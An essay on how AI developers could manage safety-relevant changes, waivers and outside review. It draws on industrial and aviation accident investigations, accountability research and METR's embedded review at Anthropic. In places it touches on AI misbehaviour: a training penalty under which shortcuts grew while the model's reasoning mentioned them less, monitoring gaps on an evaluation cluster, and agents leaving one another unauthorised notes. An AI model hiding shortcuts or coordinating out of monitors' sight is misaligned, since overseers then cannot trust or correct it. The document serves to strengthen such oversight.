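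No approval procedure would have caught this error, because nobody was asking for approval. Catching it requires the developer to compare what is running with what reviewers approved. Before each training run, software could list which parts of the model's output each reward or penalty has access to, and block the run if the list differs from the approved one. That would catch a wrong setting but not an approved setting with an unexpected effect. To detect unexpected effects, the developer needs a measure of shortcuts that does not depend on the model's reasoning, such as an inspection of its finished solutions. If shortcuts become more common in the solutions while the reasoning mentions them less, something has gone wrong, whatever the cause.

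### What accident investigations can and cannot establish

The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, has repeatedly found poorly managed changes among the causes. Its 2001 safety bulletin on managing change describes a 1998 fire at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington. A power cut had left a large drum partly full of hot, heavy oil, and staff could not cool it in the usual way. They let it stand for more than a day and then opened it. The oil was still hot enough to ignite in air, and the fire killed six people. Although nobody had altered any equipment, the board concluded that management of change should also cover departures from normal operation.

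A plant can also start a procedure and not complete it. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 killed 15 people in and around office trailers that BP had placed near a hazardous unit. The board found that BP had begun a management-of-change review for one of these trailers, but contractors moved in before the follow-up work was complete. A comparable failure in the filter example would be evaluators starting as soon as they had submitted the form. Software can prevent this by blocking the exemption until every required person has signed.

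These investigations explain convincingly how an unreviewed change leads to an accident, but not how many accidents review prevents. Even a count of accidents that followed unreviewed changes would be hard to interpret. Suppose a fifth of a company's accidents followed such changes. If only 1% of its changes skipped review, those changes were far more dangerous than the rest. If half skipped review, they were safer than the rest, perhaps because staff sent the riskier changes to reviewers. A company that wanted to know whether its review procedure worked would also have to count the changes that weren't followed by accidents.

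### Does having to explain a decision improve it?

Better-controlled evidence comes from hundreds of psychology experiments on accountability, in which some participants expect to justify their judgements to another person and others do not. The results suggest that requiring people to fill in a form does not necessarily make them careful.

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research and found that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. People think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose views they do not know. It also helps if that person is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and how the decision was made. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability "do not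 have beneficial effects on judgment and choice".

The timing of a justification requirement matters. In a 1983 experiment, Tetlock gave people the evidence from a murder case in different orders. Those who did not expect to explain their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first. People who knew in advance that they would have to explain it avoided this error. Telling people only after they had read the evidence did not help, because they had already formed an impression of the case and having to justify it did not change that.

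This is the best support for the objection that forms invite rationalisation. An evaluator who has already promised results to a manager will use the form to defend a position when asking for the filter to be switched off. If the evaluator also knows that the approver always accepts the phrase "internal use only", the form will contain that phrase. *Do the Right Thing* similarly found that, in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, accountability sometimes led advertising-agency staff to emphasize what the people they answered to would accept, at the expense of the most accurate information.

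Professionals sometimes respond differently. Accountable Governance, a Dutch research project, describes an experiment in which regulators and students received conflicting and incomplete information. Accountability improved the regulators' recall and kept them from giving too much weight to the latest information. A regulator's ordinary work may resemble a safety review more than an advertising meeting does, but neither experiment involved a decision about a hazardous change.

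The research suggests how to design and use the form. Staff should submit it while they are still choosing between options, and it should ask which narrower options they considered. The company should assign the reviewer only after the request is written, so that staff can't tailor it to the reviewer's known views. The form should also ask what evidence would show that the request is a mistake, because staff can't answer that with a stock phrase.

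It also matters whether people are judged by how they decided or by the result, a distinction that Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) discuss in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*. In a drifting organization, judging by results makes the drift worse, because nearly every relaxation turns out well before one goes wrong. The managers at Flixborough would have had good results to report for almost two months before the explosion.

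A written justification has some use even if the person who wrote it is biased, because it leaves a record. Other people can challenge a bad reason and compare it with the reason given for the previous relaxation, which they cannot do if nobody wrote the reasons down.

### Slow reviews and "minor" changes

Formal review slows people down. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, which covers 266 experiments, found that the most common effect of accountability was that people took longer to decide. Some of that delay is intended, because it gives people time to notice problems. The Flixborough inquiry believed that if the plant had stayed shut for several days to inspect the other reactors, staff would have had time to recognize at least some of the problems with the pipe.

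Giving every change a full review would still stall a developer's work. Suppose, again with invented figures, that staff make 200 changes a week that touch a safeguard, and that a full review takes two people three hours each. That is 1,200 hours a week, or 30 people working full time. If a ten-minute screening were enough for nine changes in ten, the total would fall to about 33 hours of screening and 120 hours of review, which four people could handle.

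The third problem is that screening gives anyone in a hurry a reason to call a change minor. Often people sincerely believe that it is, and everyone at the Flixborough meeting would have called the pipe minor. AXA XL's *Replacement in Kind* (2020), an insurer's guideline, describes recognizing that a change is happening as one of the more basic problems in managing change.

The nuclear industry deals with this by limiting what plants may call maintenance. Guidance on the NRC's rule gained clearer limits when the agency reviewed it. Connecting new equipment to a safety-related power supply does not qualify, and neither does adopting a new fuel design. An AI developer could similarly list changes that are never minor, such as turning off a monitor, giving agents a new route to the network, or altering what a training penalty can read. It could also have someone outside the team recheck a random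 sample of the changes staff had called minor. If 5% of those were really major, a weekly sample of 20 would include one on average. Staff would also know that their labels might be checked.

On balance, every relaxation should have a written record that gives the reason and the name of the person responsible, because this takes only a few minutes and lets others see how relaxations add up. Formal approval from outside the team is worthwhile only for changes that fail the screening or appear on the list.

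Staff should be able to tighten a safeguard without waiting for approval, since they may need to do it within minutes. The change still needs a review afterwards, because a change meant to improve safety may not work as intended. The cooling water at Flixborough was meant to make a leak less dangerous, and Google's penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts.

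## How can waivers and deferred safety work be kept from becoming permanent?

A waiver is recorded permission to depart from a safety requirement in a specific case. Even a properly approved waiver can outlast its reason. A team allowed to work without a filter for two weeks will usually find in the third week that nothing bad has happened, and nobody gains by pointing out that the permission has expired. Deferred safety work has much the same effect without anyone asking permission, because the repair or the missing monitor stays on a to-do list.

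### Two records from the shuttle programme

Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at NASA's Marshall center, imposed a launch constraint in July 1985 after a primary O-ring in a nozzle joint failed to seal. By Marshall's definition, a constraint stood until someone had fixed the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy could also waive it, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that he did so for six flights in a row. Five of those flights came back with new signs of hot gas at the joints, and he then waived the constraint for Challenger.

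Mulloy told the Commission that the constraint required reviewers to check whether the latest damage was "within our experience base", so it did nothing to stop the standard from slipping. NASA's rules required Marshall to report constraints to the management level above, but neither of the top two levels knew about this one. It also applied to a different joint from the one that destroyed Challenger, which was between booster segments, and Marshall's record for those joints showed no similar constraint. The Commission's hearings also turned up an entry recording the constraint as closed on 18 December 1985, six weeks before the accident. Mulloy and a colleague said that the entry was an error and that they had rejected a proposal to close the constraint.

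NASA had also granted an older waiver for the same boosters. Its rules required important systems to survive a single failure. In December 1982, it reclassified the segment joints as having no dependable backup seal. It waived the requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch, and Challenger flew with the same design nearly three years later. NASA also deferred work on the joints. In April 1984, headquarters asked for a formal review of the seals by 30 May. According to the Commission, the final answer came in August 1985. Missing the deadline had no consequence, so eight shuttles flew between the due date and the answer.

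The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) counted 4,222 critical items on the space shuttle, components whose failure could destroy it and kill its crew. About three-quarters of them (3,233) had waivers, and more than 36% of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. NASA kept the waivers in a database, but only the database's most expert users could work with the waiver section.

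NASA then spent two years reviewing every waiver and cut the total from nearly 6,000, on a broader count than the board's, to about 500. Kelly (2005), in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, reported that many of the discarded waivers were duplicates or concerned parts that no longer flew. The review therefore reduced paperwork much more than it reduced danger, though it did let managers see the waivers that mattered. NASA had carried out a similar review after Challenger, and most of the waivers in force in 2003 had been in force since then. These reviews have little lasting effect if the waivers they keep have no end date.

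### Broken equipment on aircraft

Airliners routinely fly with broken equipment, and the rules that allow this are the best-developed example of exceptions that expire. Each airline has a minimum equipment list, which names the items that may be out of order and the conditions for flying without them. For example, an aircraft that won't fly at night may not need a working landing light. The airline bases its list on a master list for the aircraft type and may make it stricter but not looser. Any item that affects airworthiness and is not on the list must work.

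The FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) describes four repair categories. Category B items need repair within three calendar days, category C within ten and category D within 120, not counting the day of discovery. Category A items each have their own limit. An airline may extend a B or C limit once, by no more than its original length, and must notify the FAA within 24 hours. Any further extension, or any extension for A and D items, needs the FAA's agreement. An airline can therefore leave a category C fault unrepaired for at most 20 days without that agreement.

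When the time runs out, the aircraft is no longer airworthy and may not take off. Nobody has to decide to ground it, and a manager who wants it to fly has to persuade the regulator. The FAA can withdraw the airline's right to grant extensions if it sees abuse. Some airlines may temporarily extend their maintenance intervals, but the FAA's *N 8900.223* (2013) prohibits them from using that permission to extend the limits in a minimum equipment list.

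Supervisors are also supposed to review how many deferred items each aircraft has, because a fault in one system can make a fault in another more serious. A flight's release papers should include the deferred items and the limits they impose, such as a lower maximum altitude.

### Nuclear completion times and security exceptions

When equipment required by a nuclear plant's technical specifications fails, the operator must restore it within a "completion time", take another measure that the specifications permit, or shut down the reactor, according to the NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*. The NRC's *Certificate of Compliance No. 1014*, a licence document for storing spent fuel, uses the same format. It gives the operator seven days to bring a system back within its limit. It also sets in advance what the operator must do if it misses that deadline, with 12 hours for one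 follow-up action and 36 hours for another, both counted from the missed deadline.

Under a scheme approved by the NRC, a plant's operator can use its own risk model to calculate a longer completion time, up to 30 days. If anything else in the plant changes, the operator has to recalculate, within 12 hours at most if the change was unexpected. The time allowed for one broken pump therefore depends on what else is broken. An operator that needs still more time has to ask the NRC.

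Information security has deadlines too, but they are much easier to miss. An organization that cannot fix a software flaw in time usually writes a remediation plan with a due date or has a manager sign a "risk acceptance", a statement that the organization will tolerate the flaw. FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for approving cloud services, has long given suppliers 30 days to fix a high-risk flaw, 90 days for a moderate one and 180 days for a low one.

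| Exception | Who may extend the limit | What happens by default when time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Broken item on an airliner | The airline once, for categories B and C; otherwise the FAA | The aircraft may not take off |
| Failed safety equipment in a reactor | The operator, up to 30 days, if it has an approved risk programme; otherwise the NRC | The operator takes the prescribed action, which may be a shutdown |
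| Known flaw in a cloud service under FedRAMP | The government customer, if it accepts the supplier's reasons | The service keeps running, the item becomes overdue, and the supplier may eventually lose its approval |
| Risk acceptance inside a company | Often the manager who signed it | Often nothing |

AI developers are software companies, so their habits are probably closer to the last row than the first. To copy aviation, they would decide, when granting an exception, what will stop if the exception expires.

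### An exception registry for an AI developer

An exception registry is a single list of all open waivers and deferred safety issues, with owners and expiry dates. Suppose a developer's monitoring tool reads the transcripts of its AI agents on every computing cluster except the one its evaluators use, and connecting that cluster will take six weeks. OpenAI's monitors had a similar gap before the July 2026 incident. The entry below is an invented example of how the developer might record the gap.

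| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The monitoring tool reads every agent's transcript |
| Departure | The evaluation cluster is not connected |
| Reason | The tool cannot yet read the cluster's log format |
| Owner | The head of infrastructure, who can assign engineers to the repair |
| Approver | The head of security, who does not need the evaluation results |
| Compensating measure | No outside network access; a security engineer reads 50 randomly chosen transcripts a day |
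| Expiry | 30 days after approval |
| Default at expiry | The cluster's scheduling software refuses new jobs |
| Renewal | Once, for up to 30 days, by a reviewer outside both teams; after that, only by a board committee |
| Linked entries | Earlier exceptions to this requirement, and all other open exceptions on this cluster |

The 30-day limit is deliberately shorter than the time the work needs, so on day 30 the owner has to show an outside reviewer that the work is about two-thirds done. If the work has not started, the reviewer finds out after a month instead of a year.

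A compensating measure is rarely as good as the safeguard it replaces. Suppose 1% of transcripts show agents leaving one another unauthorised notes. The engineer who reads 50 transcripts a day has a 1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39% chance of seeing at least one such note on a given day, and about a 97% chance over a week. That may be acceptable for a month on a cluster with no outside connection. It would be a poor permanent arrangement because the engineer, unlike monitoring software, will tire of reading transcripts.

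The person who needs an exception should not be the one who grants or renews it. After the Columbia accident, investigators recommended that an independent engineering authority control all technical requirements and waivers. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the investigation board, in a report by the aviation journalist Warwick.

Ending an exception automatically when it expires is not always safe. For example, if an exception lets a monitoring tool use an outdated password, revoking the password would switch off the monitor. In that case, the default should be to pause the agents that the tool monitors. OpenAI already pauses some work automatically when an alert goes unacknowledged, and an expired exception could trigger the same response.

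Deferred work belongs in the registry even though nobody asked for an exception. If a safety task passes its due date, the software should automatically open an entry, name the task's owner and set a deadline for deciding what to do about it. At NASA, someone would then have had to make that decision about the overdue review of the seals by June 1984.

Launch reviewers should receive a list of every open exception that affects the model they are reviewing, much as an airline's flight papers include deferred repairs. A short list is best, and its length depends on how long exceptions stay open.

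### How many exceptions are open at once

Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, gives the average number of exceptions in force:

average number open = number opened per month × average months open

The average number of exceptions in force equals the rate at which they are granted multiplied by the average time each stays open. This holds even if exceptions arrive irregularly, as long as the list is not steadily growing or shrinking. If a company grants ten a month and each stays open for six months, 60 are in force on average. A two-month limit would reduce that to 20 without reducing the number granted.

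Reducing the number of open exceptions can reduce risk more than proportionally, because exceptions interact. Sixty open exceptions make 1,770 pairs (60 × 59 / 2), while 20 make only 190. Most pairs are unrelated, but a missing monitor and an extra network permission may each be harmless alone and dangerous together, and someone has to notice that both exceptions are open.

Renewals can undo all of this. If teams may renew a two-month exception as often as they like, and reviewers grant 90% of requests, the average exception lasts

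2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 months

and 200 are in force, more than three times as many as under a six-month limit without renewals. If reviewers stay just as lenient but can renew only once, the average falls to 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 months, and 38 are in force. A limit on renewals therefore matters more than the length of the first term, and it works even if the reviewers are soft.

A cap on the number of open exceptions is a useful backstop. If teams open ten exceptions a month and the cap is 30, exceptions can stay open for no more than three months on average. Once the registry is full, a team that wants a new exception has to get an old one closed, which gives teams a reason to care whether others finish their repairs. The cap needs to allow for emergencies. People may also be tempted to get around it by combining several departures into one entry or not recording them. The unit of counting matters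 too, as NASA found when a single type of problem could produce hundreds of waivers. Each entry should cover one requirement on one system.

An average age can also hide a few very old exceptions. If a company has 19 exceptions that are a week old and one that is ten years old, their average age is about six months. Managers should therefore see the age of the oldest exception as well as the total number.

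### How people get round an expiry date

The simplest way for a waiver to become permanent is through repeated renewal. In 2006 the US Defense Department waived, for one year, a law limiting its purchases of certain British-made items. It had granted similar waivers since 1998, according to the Federal Register's *Waiver of 10 U.S.C. 2534 for Certain Defense Items* (2006). This case concerned procurement, not safety, and the department may well have wanted a permanent policy. But it shows that an annual expiry date will not end a waiver if the same office can renew it each year for the same reason. It helps to require new evidence for each renewal and to send each one to someone more senior than the last approver.

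People can also reclassify the problem. NASA's problem-reporting database included foam strikes on the shuttle's heat shield only if managers had declared them "in-flight anomalies". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this hid the full extent of the trend. Under FedRAMP's deadlines, a supplier has three times as long to fix a flaw if it is downgraded from high to moderate risk. The lower rating is sometimes correct, so changes should be allowed if someone outside the team approves them and the registry keeps the original date and rating.

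A third possibility is that someone records a repair that has not worked. If a technician signs off a fault and logs it again the next morning, the clock restarts. The registry therefore links entries about the same requirement, and a second person should test the repair before closing an entry. Such a check would probably have caught the mistaken closure of the O-ring constraint.

Finally, an organization can lengthen the time limit itself. The NRC drew up a model application that certain plants could use to request seven days, instead of 72 hours, to restore half of a system that sprays water inside the reactor building. It did this publicly and relied on engineering analyses, so this was hardly an evasion. But with the extension, a plant could have the equipment out of service for more than twice as long and still report that it had met every deadline. A company that tracks only the share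 of exceptions closed on time would miss this, so it should also track how many days each safeguard was missing.

### Do deadlines shorten exposure?

The best evidence comes from software security, where researchers can see when a flaw was reported and when it was fixed. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that the company responsible for a flaw was about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment once the flaw was public. The study measured the effect of publication, which is a consequence rather than a deadline, but the finding is relevant because an enforced deadline works by making a consequence certain.

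Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has combined the two. It gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw and then publishes the details, with up to 14 days' grace if a fix is about to appear. The company cannot move the deadline. The team reported that companies took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. There was no comparison group, and companies may have become faster for other reasons, but the team reported only one missed deadline in 2021.

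The evidence on government mandates is less clear. In 2021 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to fix a list of flaws that attackers were already exploiting, normally within two weeks for recent ones. Two years later it reported that agencies fixed listed flaws an average of nine days faster than other flaws, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. The deadline probably doesn't explain all of that difference, since agencies have good reason to hurry when attackers are already exploiting a flaw.

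The evidence on deferred maintenance comes mainly from accidents. Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed off California in January 2000, killing all 88 people aboard, after the threads failed on a part that moves the horizontal tail. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed insufficient lubrication. In 1987 the airline lubricated the part every 500 flight hours. By 1996, after several extensions, the interval was eight months, or roughly 2,550 flight hours. The investigators concluded that the longer interval, which the FAA had approved, made it more likely that a missed or inadequate lubrication would wear down the threads. Outside approval is evidently not enough if the approver compares each extension only with the previous one.

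This evidence doesn't establish that expiring exceptions prevent accidents, and the software figures leave out the problems that rushed repairs can cause. But it does suggest that a deadline shortens exposure mainly when something happens automatically once it passes. Adding an expiry date and a default takes an AI developer little effort, and most of the work is the repair it had already agreed to do.

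### What AI developers have disclosed

Little seems to be public about how AI developers track their exceptions. Anthropic promises to report deviations from its safety policy, but it and OpenAI have so far disclosed only individual cases. Outsiders can't tell from these how many exceptions are open at either company or how old they are.

Both companies probably keep some kind of register, because each says it is certified under ISO 27001, an international information security standard that requires a responsible person to accept any risk that remains after treatment. But a register built for information security may list stolen laptops and unpatched servers but omit a misuse filter that evaluators have switched off or a monitor that does not yet cover every cluster.

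A developer could publish how many exceptions it opened in a quarter, how many are open now, how long they last on average and the age of the oldest, without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Outsiders could then roughly check the figures against each other. For example, ten new exceptions a month lasting two months on average should leave about 20 open at once. If the company reported 60, either its list was growing or one of the figures was wrong.

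## Do rotating or outside reviewers catch what insiders have come to accept?

Approval forms and expiring waivers depend on a reviewer, and they achieve little if that reviewer has come to accept the same departures from standards as the team. An outside reviewer can also accept this drift, as the FAA did when it approved Alaska Airlines' longer lubrication intervals.

Familiarity and dependence could both weaken a reviewer's judgement. Someone who passed a small departure from the standard last year will find it awkward to reject a slightly larger one now, and may no longer notice it. A reviewer who needs the company's next contract has a reason to be lenient. Rotation addresses familiarity by bringing in a new person. Independent pay and appointment address dependence, because the company can no longer reward a lenient review. Publication rights let the reviewer tell outsiders about a bad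 finding, so the company can't quietly ignore it.

### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on reviewers who depend on those they review comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories, run with the state's pollution regulator.

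The researchers left about half of the factories under the old system. For the others, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (airborne dust and soot). The researchers' own measurements put the figure at 59%, so auditors were missing or hiding most violations. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to wrongly report a reading as within the limit. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

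Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the factory was not paying them. A lack of skill is therefore unlikely to explain the false reports.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial cannot show which mattered most. It also dealt mainly with auditors who must have known their readings were wrong, whereas the reviewers at NASA believed what they signed. Changing who pays the auditors removes a reason to lie, but it may do less to correct someone who sincerely thinks a damaged seal is normal. Engineers can also measure a chimney's smoke a second time, but nobody has an equally settled way to measure the danger of an AI model.

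### Inspectors who return to the same site

In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when one of them had audited the factory before. They also reported fewer when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, which fits the result from Gujarat.

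Florida's restaurant inspections show a similar pattern. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) found that inspectors new to a restaurant reported 12.7% to 17.5% more violations than inspectors who had been there before. If the new inspectors' counts were right, the returning inspectors missed or let pass about 11% to 15% of the violations.

A falling count could also mean that the site had improved. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) dealt with this problem by comparing the results of US Food and Drug Administration inspections at medical-device plants with the plants' subsequent product recalls. If inspectors are paying attention, plants with bad inspection results should have more recalls. These plants did have more recalls, but the link weakened when the same investigator kept coming back.

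None of these studies assigned inspectors at random. An agency might send the same person back to a difficult plant because that person knows it best. Still, the results agree across three very different settings, and the recall study's findings are hard to explain by improvement at the plants.

### Why rotating audit partners has done less

Accountants have the longest experience of compulsory rotation. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the partner leading the audit of a US listed company has had to step down after five years and stay off that company's audit for another five. Researchers have looked for better audits after these changes of partner, with disappointing results.

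Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) used unusually good data from the US audit regulator in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*. They found no evidence that audits got worse over a partner's term, and little sign that a new partner improved them. Chi, Huang and colleagues (2009) also found no improvement after Taiwan introduced compulsory rotation.

Two other studies are more encouraging about rotation. Carey and Simnett (2006) found that Australian audit partners who had served a client for a long time were less likely to warn that it might fail. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied the corrections that auditors in China demanded before companies published their accounts. Corrections were more common in a new partner's first year and in the departing partner's last year. The departing partner did not have a fresh view of the client but knew that somebody else would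 soon read the files. Rotation may therefore work partly because partners know their work will be checked, which would also help explain why repeat measurements worked in Gujarat.

The results may be weak because a new audit partner usually comes from the same firm as the old one. The new partner is less familiar with the client, but the firm still depends on the client's fees.

Alternating between institutions appears to make a bigger difference. Federal and state regulators take turns examining many US banks on a schedule fixed by law. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found that federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. The fixed schedule meant that federal examiners had not simply picked worse banks. Both regulators kept returning to the same banks, so unfamiliarity with them does not explain the gap either.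 Replacing one employee with another from the same department of a company would probably make less difference.

Rotation also loses expertise, and a new reviewer who doesn't understand the plant can miss as much as a veteran who has stopped looking. Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002) found that companies' financial reports were of lower quality in the first two or three years with a new audit firm, and found no decline with long-serving firms. Large audit firms surveyed by the US Government Accountability Office in 2003 expected a first-year audit to cost over 20% more than later ones. The supply-chain study also found that less experienced and less trained teams reported fewer violations.

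### How the FAA came to rely on Boeing

The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's staff act on its behalf, an arrangement that failed at Boeing. It does this mainly for their expertise, since it cannot employ enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. In 2019 the agency's acting head told Congress that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

The FAA once appointed these representatives individually. From 2009, it let Boeing select them and run the organization they worked in. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw its roughly 1,500 members, while Boeing paid them and controlled their careers. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

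According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing as the project went on, from 28 of 87 certification plans at first to 79 of 91 by November 2016. Meanwhile, Boeing was giving more power to MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes. Barkett and colleagues note that an assessment found each change acceptable. They argue that decades of mostly successful cooperation had led the FAA to trust Boeing instead of verifying its work. FAA managers also overruled their own engineers who raised concerns about certification.

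In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the outcome catastrophic. The US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX found that several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, and that the FAA had no record of being told.

The crashes killed 346 people. Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that requires the FAA to approve individual representatives and forbids their employer from interfering with their work. The law changes who appoints the representatives, but they still work for Boeing.

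The accident record alone can't prove that delegation caused the crashes, because the same system had approved many safe aircraft. But Boeing's representatives had none of the safeguards that helped in Gujarat. The company chose and paid them, and too few outsiders could repeat their work.

### Inspectors stationed at nuclear plants

The NRC addresses the shortage of expertise differently. It stations at least two of its own inspectors at each US nuclear power site, where they work every day and get to know the equipment. They can stay at one site for up to seven years. This limit is a compromise, because an inspector needs perhaps a year to learn a plant and would spend half of a two-year term doing so, while a career at one site would risk the problem seen in the inspection records.

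The inspectors depend very little on the plant they inspect. The NRC hires, pays and promotes them. The industry funds most of the NRC's budget, but through fees that the agency sets, much as a central fund paid the factories' auditors in Gujarat. Federal rules require plant operators to give resident inspectors immediate access, equivalent to that of regular employees, and forbid staff to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The NRC publishes the inspectors' reports and can order a reactor to shut down. Operators also review one another's plants in a separate programme.

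No trial has tested the seven-year limit, and inspectors who know a plant well can still miss a problem if they don't look in the right place. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, although the NRC had inspectors stationed there.

### What Anthropic's rules require

For years, outside evaluators usually saw an AI model only shortly before its release, when it was nearly finished. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing this late could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo also pointed out that much of the risk lies in a company's monitoring and procedures, which testing a model reveals little about.

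Anthropic has two arrangements for outside review. The first, set out in the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, covers the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. An outside reviewer receives the report, with only legally necessary redactions, within a week of the board receiving it. The reviewer then has 30 days to comment publicly on the report's reasoning and conclusions, and on whether the redactions in the public version are justified.

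The policy bars the reviewing organization, the people doing the review and their superiors from having a financial interest in Anthropic. Those individuals also may not have family ties, romantic relationships or a shared home with anyone at the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed its procedures. The policy sets no limit on how many years the same reviewer may serve.

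The main weakness is the trigger for a full review. Anthropic must hold one only if it has concluded that a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public report leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's own leaders make the first judgement, and they share the second with the board and the trust. A company that had grown used to fast progress might therefore fail to see that a review was due. The trust can request a review at any time, which helps if the trustees are paying close attention. Even then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether to go ahead, and the reviewer's comments may arrive after that decision.

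### METR inside Anthropic

The second arrangement uses embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work on these terms. Its six members use company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues, and compares the team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks.

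Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, including customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

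These terms are much better than the earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed part of the company's August report. The reviewers worked from that report alone, and Anthropic could have stopped them from publishing. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but the power to block publication can make reviewers cautious even if the company never uses it.

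The first results of deeper access came out on 5 November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outside reviewers are there to raise disagreements like this, but this one doesn't show that insiders had drifted, because the evidence was ambiguous and Anthropic may have read it correctly.

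A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration.

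Those figures matter for the trigger described above, because a model can cross Anthropic's threshold if progress doubles compared with a period without much help from AI, and if the automation of research is plausibly part of the reason. METR's central estimate is close to a doubling, but the uncertainty extends well to both sides. Whether Anthropic has to hold a full external review may therefore depend on Anthropic's own judgement of a question on which careful people can differ.

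The study also shows how much can be left out even when an outside reviewer has the right to publish. For this work, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced in October. METR disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up rival developers, a legitimate concern that would also justify redacting much of what matters. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. Readers know about the redactions and the dropped check only because METR was free to disclose them.

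### How independent is METR?

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the study, apart from free use of its models. But evaluators need access to companies to do their work, and METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access. The threat of losing access may therefore influence an evaluator much as the threat of losing a fee would.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges believes METR would probably have to withdraw if accountants' rules applied. Anthropic's policy on reviewers would rule out a shared home, but not a friendship or a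 shared office building.

One member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic and declined the resulting offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict check the person's work. That was a sensible response, but the field is small, and the people best able to judge a frontier developer are often those it would most like to hire. In accounting, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act addresses this problem by making members of an audit team wait a year before they take a senior financial post at the client.

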